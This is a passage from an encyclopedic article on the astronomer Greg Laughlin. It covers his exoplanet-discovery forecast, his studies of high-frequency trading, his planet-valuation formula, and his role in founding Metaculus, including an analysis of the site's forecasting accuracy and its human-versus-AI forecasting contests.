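where x is the planet's mass in Earth masses, minus 1. A planet with the Earth's mass scores 1, one twice as heavy scores 0.80, and one about seven times as heavy scores 0.01. The temperature scores use the same formula with 75 in place of 0.5 and x as the temperature minus 323 kelvin. They are close to 1 between 248 and 398 kelvin and almost 0 outside that range. The upper limit is above the boiling point of water because the formula uses the temperature directly under the star and ignores the atmosphere. By that measure the Earth is at about 394 kelvin.

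The best planet on the list, Gliese 581 d, scored only 0.01. Arbesman and Laughlin took the highest score from each year and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

H(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date when the curve reaches one half and R is its steepness. They counted the discovery as the moment when the curve reached 0.999.

To see how much the answer depended on which planets astronomers happened to have found, they resampled the list, drawing 370 planets at random each time with repeats allowed. The radial velocity method gives only a minimum mass, so they also assigned each planet found that way a random orbital tilt and recalculated its mass. They then fitted a new curve, and repeated the process until they had 10,000 usable curves. The median predicted date was early May 2011. The chance of a discovery was two-thirds by the end of 2013 and 75 per cent by 2020, but did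 not reach 95 per cent until 2264.

Arbesman and Laughlin called a discovery by the middle of 2011 highly probable and suggested an error of about a month either way. Their results do not support this, because half the curves gave a date later than early May 2011 and a third gave one after 2013. The one-month error came mainly from testing different cut-offs, with 0.99 giving early April and 0.9999 giving early June.

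The data also gave little information about how steeply the curve should rise, since most planets scored 0. In their published example, the curve climbs from 0.01 to 0.999 in about five months, even though they knew only the year of each discovery. They acknowledged that the fits were very sensitive to their starting values and that the method ignored improvements in technology.

In late September 2010, soon after the forecast, Vogt, Butler and their colleagues announced a planet that might have fulfilled it. They reported that Gliese 581 g was at least 3.1 times as heavy as the Earth and orbited in the middle of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances where liquid water could exist on the surface. A team based in Geneva soon reported that it could not find the planet in its own data. In a 2014 Science paper cited in the encyclopedia entry *Gliese 581 b*, Paul Robertson and colleagues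 argued that activity on the star had produced signals that looked like planets in the habitable zone. Even if Gliese 581 g were real, its mass score would be at most 0.40, too low to meet the forecast's standard.

Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as the discovery:

| What the planet must be | Early example | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-sized, at any temperature | Kepler-20 e and f | December 2011 |
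| In the habitable zone, several times the Earth's mass | GJ 667C c | 2011–2012 |
| Earth-sized and in the habitable zone, mass not measured | Kepler-186 f | April 2014 |
| In the habitable zone, minimum mass close to the Earth's | Proxima Centauri b | August 2016 |
| In the habitable zone, with both mass and size measured | TRAPPIST-1 e | February 2017 |

Proxima Centauri b is the fairest test, because the score uses mass and temperature but not size. Its minimum mass is about 1.3 times the Earth's, for a mass score of 0.98, and its temperature is within the range. It was discovered five years after the median date, so the headline forecast was wrong. The full distribution did better, since it gave roughly a 30 per cent chance that the discovery would take at least that long.

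### Signals between Chicago and New York

Laughlin had much more data to work with in finance. In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), Laughlin, Aguirre and Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, measured how fast news of a price change travelled between the two cities. The paper appeared in a finance journal in 2014. Laughlin and Aguirre were working together more than two years before they founded Metaculus.

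Traders in the Chicago area buy and sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades on exchanges in New Jersey. When the futures price changes, the price of SPY usually follows, so high-frequency trading firms can profit if they learn of the change first.

The team had records for 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, with times accurate to the millisecond. They looked for every millisecond in which the futures price rose or fell. There were about 10,000 rises on a typical day. For each change, they measured how orders for SPY shifted in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after, reversing the sign when the price had fallen. Averaging the results mostly cancelled out unrelated orders and left a clear response, whose delay gave the latency. Astronomers use much the same approach when they combine many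 weak measurements to find a planet.

In early 2010 there was no significant response within 7 milliseconds, but by August 2012 the delay had fallen by about 3 milliseconds. In August 2010 Spread Networks opened a more direct fibre-optic line, which cut the journey from between 7.25 and 7.95 milliseconds to about 6.65. Microwave networks followed from 2011. Their signals arrive sooner because light travels faster through air than through glass and the towers can follow a straighter route. Laughlin and colleagues used public licence records to reconstruct 15 of these networks and estimated that signals took 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds to cross them. They put the cost of all these improvements at more than $500 million, about the same as their rough estimate of the extra profit from trading SPY alone over the period.

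Light takes 3.93 milliseconds to cover the 1,179 kilometres between the two exchanges, yet by 2012 part of the response came sooner. Either trading programs were predicting price changes in Chicago, or firms were sending orders to both exchanges at prearranged times. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 3-millisecond fall came from faster communication and how much from better prediction. The licence records help because they show independently that much faster links were being built. Laughlin and Aguirre later worked with computer scientists on using similar microwave links to speed up the ordinary internet.

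### Does winning 51 per cent of trades guarantee a profit?

In 2014 the trading firm Virtu Financial disclosed that it had lost money on only one day out of 1,238. In *Insights Into High Frequency Trading From The Virtu Initial Public Offering* (2014), Laughlin used this disclosure and Nasdaq data to study how a firm could profit so consistently. Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, a fierce attack on high-frequency trading, had just come out. Laughlin concluded that Virtu's figures were "largely at odds with the currently popular viewpoint".

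A small advantage becomes very reliable over many trades, but winning 51 per cent of them does not guarantee a profit, despite a popular claim encouraged by Virtu's record. Suppose every trade wins or loses the same amount and the results are independent. After n trades, the average profit is 0.02n stakes and the typical random variation is about √n stakes, so the profit is about 0.02√n times the variation.

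At 10,000 trades a day this ratio is 2 and the chance of a losing day is about 2.3 per cent, so the firm should expect about 28 losing days in 1,238. At 40,000 trades the ratio is 4 and the chance falls to 0.003 per cent, so even one losing day in the whole period would be unlikely. Virtu's actual record is consistent with about 25,000 such trades a day.

A firm that wins 51 per cent of its trades still loses money, even before fees, if its average loss is more than about 4 per cent larger than its average win. Trades are also not fully independent, because one sudden market move can cause losses on thousands of them at once. The Wall Street Journal's headline said the odds meant Virtu's losing day "Shouldn't Have Happened at All". If a calculation makes something that did happen look almost impossible, its assumptions are probably wrong.

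### The price of a planet

In March 2009, days after NASA launched the Kepler telescope, Laughlin published a formula that gave planets a value in dollars. Lee Billings, in Gizmodo, called it "half-whimsical", but its serious purpose was to judge, independently of the press, whether a new "Earth-like" planet deserved excitement. It used the planet's mass and estimated temperature, and the age, type and brightness of its star. Laughlin set the scale using the price of land in the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog. The dollar amounts are therefore arbitrary, and the formula is mainly useful for comparing planets.

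Gliese 581 c, which some then considered the most Earth-like planet known, was worth about $160. Mars was worth about $14,000, and Earth about $5 quadrillion, or roughly 100 times the world's annual economic output. Centauri Dreams reported that Laughlin created a prize for the first planet to reach a million dollars.

The formula's value for Venus depended almost entirely on what the user knew about the planet. In an interview quoted in *I Bid $28,000 for Mars* (2011), Laughlin said Venus was worth about one and a half quadrillion dollars if the formula allowed for its bright, reflective clouds. Astronomers in the early 20th century had taken these for water clouds and imagined a warm, humid world. With the actual surface temperature, which is high enough to melt lead, the value fell to a trillionth of a cent, according to The Marginalian (2013). Laughlin compared the difference to the dot-com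 bubble of the 1990s, when investors paid enormous prices for internet companies before finding out what they were worth.

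## How Laughlin came to co-found Metaculus

Laughlin and Aguirre had worked together on trading signals before they founded Metaculus with Wainwright in late 2015. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from Aguirre. Laughlin's blog posts from those months show what he wanted to forecast, but he did not explain in them why he joined.

### Who started it, and why

In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, Aguirre (2016) complained about experts who call a catastrophe unlikely but will not say whether they mean 0.0001 per cent or 10 per cent. Without a number, nobody can decide how much to spend on preventing one disaster rather than another. He wanted a "probability map" of possible futures, made by splitting large questions into small ones. For a nuclear war that begins in Estonia, forecasters would estimate the chance of large protests by ethnic Russians, then the chance that NATO sends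 more troops if the protests happen, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of that route to war.

Such a map would need many contributors, a way to find the best forecasters among them and a system for combining their answers. Aguirre wrote that he had started Metaculus for this purpose "with several other physicists". According to Metaculus, the name comes from the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

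Aguirre gave two motives in an email interview with the physics blogger Bee soon afterwards. Originally, the Future of Life Institute needed forecasts of how technologies such as AI and genetic engineering would develop, and he preferred building a public platform to hiring a team of researchers. As the idea took shape, he and his collaborators, "including Greg Laughlin at UCSC", realised that the site could also help predict which scientific research would pay off.

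Aguirre knew that problem from the Foundational Questions Institute, which he had co-founded in 2006 to support risky research in physics. He gave the example, from his own field, of searching for evidence that our universe once collided with another. Finding it would be enormous news, but the odds are poor. He thought the search deserved a few years of a young researcher's time but not its own satellite. A funder with a reliable probability could rely less on instinct when making such choices.

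In *Scientific prediction markets*, however, PAH (2015) told amateur astronomers in the American Association of Variable Star Observers on 30 December 2015 about "a new project run by Dr. Greg Laughlin", and mentioned the other founders only as "some colleagues". These readers knew Laughlin from the transit searches of the early 2000s. The notice is good evidence that astronomers heard of the site through Laughlin, but weak evidence that he led it.

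Laughlin called Metaculus "our new website". In posts from mid-December 2015 to February 2016, ending with *Listening in* (2016), he wrote questions and urged his readers to answer them. Several questions were about exoplanets, including whether the official new names for 31 of them would catch on. Others came from his interest in data of any kind. In January he noticed that a graph of the San Lorenzo River's flow, near Santa Cruz, resembled a graph of the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect American share prices to swing. He posted one question on whether California's drought would end by spring and another on whether the VIX would pass 50 that year.

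Aguirre probably had the original idea, and Laughlin probably helped extend it to scientific research, wrote early questions and brought in astronomers. Wainwright's role is less clear. *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* (Science News, 2016) names him as a former postdoc who created the site with the two physicists, but neither physicist described his work in these early accounts. Metaculus's own history credits only Aguirre and Laughlin, and cites Laughlin's expertise in predictions ranging from the milliseconds of high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the Solar System.

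### From a question to a forecast

In its first months the site worked like this:

1. Someone wrote a yes-or-no question about the future, with resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer.
2. Each user gave a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.
3. The site took the median, or middle value, as the community's forecast. If five users said 10, 20, 30, 60 and 95 per cent, the forecast was 30 per cent, and it stayed there if the boldest user went up to 99.
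4. Once the outcome was known, users gained or lost points according to their own probability, the community's and what had happened.

The points made forecasting a game, but Aguirre cared more about the feedback. Users could learn from their mistakes, and the site could identify who was good at which subjects.

Writing a question's criteria can be the hardest step. In January 2016 Aguirre asked whether there would be a total solar eclipse on 25 June 2522. Astronomers can predict that eclipse to within minutes, so the main uncertainty is whether a future civilisation will have rearranged the Solar System. His criteria therefore required at least 95 per cent of the Moon's original structure to be unaltered, set a similar test for the Earth, and specified the calendar. He misdated the 2017 American eclipse by a week in his introduction to the question, but the error would not affect the result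 because Metaculus settles questions by their criteria alone.

Laughlin and PAH both loosely called these questions "prediction markets", and Laughlin wrote of trying to "juice some liquidity" into them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If the price is 38 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is only 20 per cent can sell, which pushes the price down. A trader with more money can push it further. Metaculus instead uses prediction aggregation, which collects probabilities directly, without trading. It originally took the median of these probabilities, which counted every user equally, regardless of confidence or wealth.

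One well-informed person can profit by correcting a market price but can hardly shift a median. However, a market must always display its price, which encourages people to copy it. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017), readers also worried about copying on Metaculus, and one admitted doing well on a rival site by imitating its best forecasters. Aguirre replied that an aggregator could hide the current forecast. Metaculus now does this when a question opens. It also gives recent predictions more weight in the median and has replaced the old points with other scores.

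The search for Planet Nine was an early test of Metaculus. In January 2016 Batygin, Laughlin's longtime collaborator, and the astronomer Mike Brown argued that an unseen planet ten times as heavy as the Earth circles the Sun about once every 20,000 years. Laughlin calculated how bright it would look at each point on its orbit and admitted to "an irresponsible atavistic premonition" about where it would turn up. Then he sent his readers to Metaculus to forecast whether astronomers would find it soon.

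Metaculus had two almost identical questions about Planet Nine, both of which resolved as "no". On *Will "Planet Nine" be discovered in 2016?*, 160 forecasters arrived at 38 per cent, while on *Will Planet Nine be found in 2016?*, 127 arrived at 29 per cent. The groups and the timing may have differed, but the nine-point gap is a reason not to read much into small differences between crowd forecasts.

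### How accurate are the forecasts?

The Brier score is the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Four of the site's forecasts from 2016 show how it works:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Nine discovered in 2016 | 0.38 | No | 0.144 |
| Planet Nine found in 2016 | 0.29 | No | 0.084 |
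| Discovery of gravitational waves announced by the end of March | 0.68 | Yes | 0.102 |
| United Kingdom votes to leave the European Union | 0.32 | Yes | 0.462 |

The average score is 0.198, slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent to everything. Without the referendum the average would be 0.110, because one surprise can matter a lot in a small sample.

The referendum result does not prove that 32 per cent was wrong, because events with that probability should happen about a third of the time. Aguirre told Science News that the aim was to get the probability rather than a "yes" or "no". Still, a rival who had said 60 per cent would have given the actual outcome nearly twice the probability that Metaculus did. That would be a reason to trust the rival a little more, but one vote alone would not be enough.

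Testing probabilities properly takes many forecasts. A 2016 check of more than 2,000 predictions by individual users found that events they called 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time. This is good calibration for a young site with 1,300 users. The effective sample was smaller, because many users answer the same question and are right or wrong together. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads is also perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts aren't useful. Good forecasts must also get close to 0 or 100 per cent when the evidence allows it. The Brier score rewards both this and calibration.

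In a blog post called *Metaculus*, Laughlin reported a Brier score of 0.117 for the site's resolved yes-or-no questions and called it "impressive". The post is undated, but it dates from 2021, since it comes just after a post in which he wrote that the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had appeared "last year". By 2021, Metaculus had about half a million predictions from more than 10,000 users.

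A forecaster who gave the correct answer a probability of 66 per cent every time would score about the same, since 0.34² is roughly 0.117. That is clearly better than 0.25, but how impressive it is depends on the questions. A forecaster who knows the odds perfectly will average about 0.05 on events that each have a true chance of 5 per cent, and about 0.24 on events that each have a true chance of 40 per cent.

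The site's own figure changes for this reason. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* tried to reproduce an overall score of 0.126 and got 0.092, then got 0.124 by changing the range of dates. For questions that resolved in 2021, the community forecast scored 0.108, and a forecast that gave more weight to users with better records scored 0.107. Aguirre had planned from the start to find the best forecasters and give their predictions more weight, but doing so barely improved the score that year. Metaculus retired the weighted version in 2024.

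Comparing forecasters is fairer when they answer the same questions. Chevalier, writing from inside Metaculus in *Predictions as public works project*, asked, "accurate compared to what other forecast?" Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared AI language models with people on 464 of the site's questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but worse ones than a group of expert forecasters.

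The experts' lead has since shrunk. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which covers Metaculus's research up to May, reports that the site's selected "Pro" forecasters beat a team of the best AI forecasting programs in four quarterly contests in 2024 and 2025, although one of the results could have been chance. By September, Wilson (2026) reported a much closer contest in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted that AI programs held five of the top ten places, including first, in the site's summer tournament. He works with a company that makes such programs, but he warned that these tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

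The crowd's forecasts are therefore well above guesswork, but they are no longer the best available, even on Metaculus's own questions.

### The pandemic article and its critics

Laughlin made his main public case for crowd forecasting in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, published in Scientific American in May 2020. He wrote it with Aguirre and Gaia Dempsey, then a consultant to Metaculus. They argued that people remember the disasters nobody foresaw but forget the ones somebody prevented. Programmers fixed the "Y2K" date error before 2000, so little went wrong and the effort came to look unnecessary.

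To act in time, planners need to know what will happen with and without a given intervention. Laughlin and his co-authors thought crowds could help, because people with different knowledge correct one another and improve with steady feedback. They did not want to leave forecasting to "pundits, analysts and the credentialed". Metaculus had collected more than 18,000 predictions about COVID-19 since late January. Its median forecast was 622 million infections worldwide, with a one-in-four chance of fewer than 210 million and the same chance of more than 1.6 billion.

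Those numbers accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it is hard to see how a hospital could have used them. Half of the probability lies in a range whose top is almost eight times its bottom. The forecast also does not separate outcomes with lockdowns from outcomes without them, the comparison the authors said planners need.

Aguirre, who had built the site to inform decisions, later raised a broader objection. When Filan (2025) asked him how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute, he answered "Surprisingly little". He said that once a question is well defined, it hardly ever matters whether the answer is 70 or 80 per cent.

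Simple arithmetic supports him. A precaution that fully prevents a loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. Raising the estimate from 70 to 80 per cent changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 70 and 80 per cent of what it would save, and few do. Raising it from 1 to 10 per cent matters much more often, because many precautions cost little compared with the disaster. Aguirre agreed that this difference is huge. He said Metaculus had put the chance of war in Ukraine much higher than most people did, and that he thought some people had left the country because of it. But he usually found more value in working out exactly what to ask.

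Metaculus now lets users compare possible futures with "conditional pairs", in which they forecast the same event twice, once assuming that something else happens and once assuming that it does not. This would have suited the pandemic better, but the forecasts can mislead. Governments are more likely to close schools when an outbreak is severe, so forecasters might expect more deaths with closures than without, even if closures save lives. De Neufville thinks decision-makers mainly need to know why something is likely and what would change it. He expects AI to answer such questions far more cheaply than a panel of people could.

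### Laughlin on AI

Laughlin has made few public statements about AI, mostly in blog posts about what the programs can do. In 2017 he trained a small program on novels by Oscar Wilde and Joris-Karl Huysmans, and it produced what he described as gibberish. In 2021 he called GPT-3 "startlingly capable". In a post from early 2024, published close to *quixotic* (2024), he wrote that in his evaluation GPT-4 "passes the Turing test effortlessly".

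He also tried GPT-4 as a forecaster in May 2023, giving it a Metaculus question about when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive. Its answer was 2030. Its training data ended in September 2021, when the Metaculus crowd expected 2042. By early 2024 the crowd had moved to October 2026, and Laughlin called the model's answer "highly prescient", though he admitted it might have been a lucky guess. This is weak evidence, because he had only one answer and compared it with a later forecast rather than the event itself.

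The same post mentions a study by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others, in which a group of language models matched the human crowd in a Metaculus competition. Laughlin wished his father had lived to see it. His father, Patrick Laughlin, was a social psychologist who studied how groups make decisions, but Laughlin did not say that this research had led him to Metaculus.

Laughlin takes no position in these posts on the dangers of AI or how to regulate it. Aguirre has called for a pause in developing human-level AI, but he was speaking for himself and the Future of Life Institute. The Metaculus dates that Laughlin quotes are users' forecasts, not necessarily his own.

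### Who runs Metaculus now

In 2017 Aguirre told Slate Star Codex that everyone involved was short of time, and that the budget was probably a fiftieth of what Tetlock had spent on his government-funded forecasting project. By 2021 the site had paid staff and was running a $50,000 tournament on AI. Dempsey had become chief executive after leading its pandemic work, and the founders would remain "centrally involved", according to the announcement on Metaculus.

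MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Turan as the current chief executive of Metaculus in *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*. Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. Aguirre still listed Metaculus among his roles in 2025.
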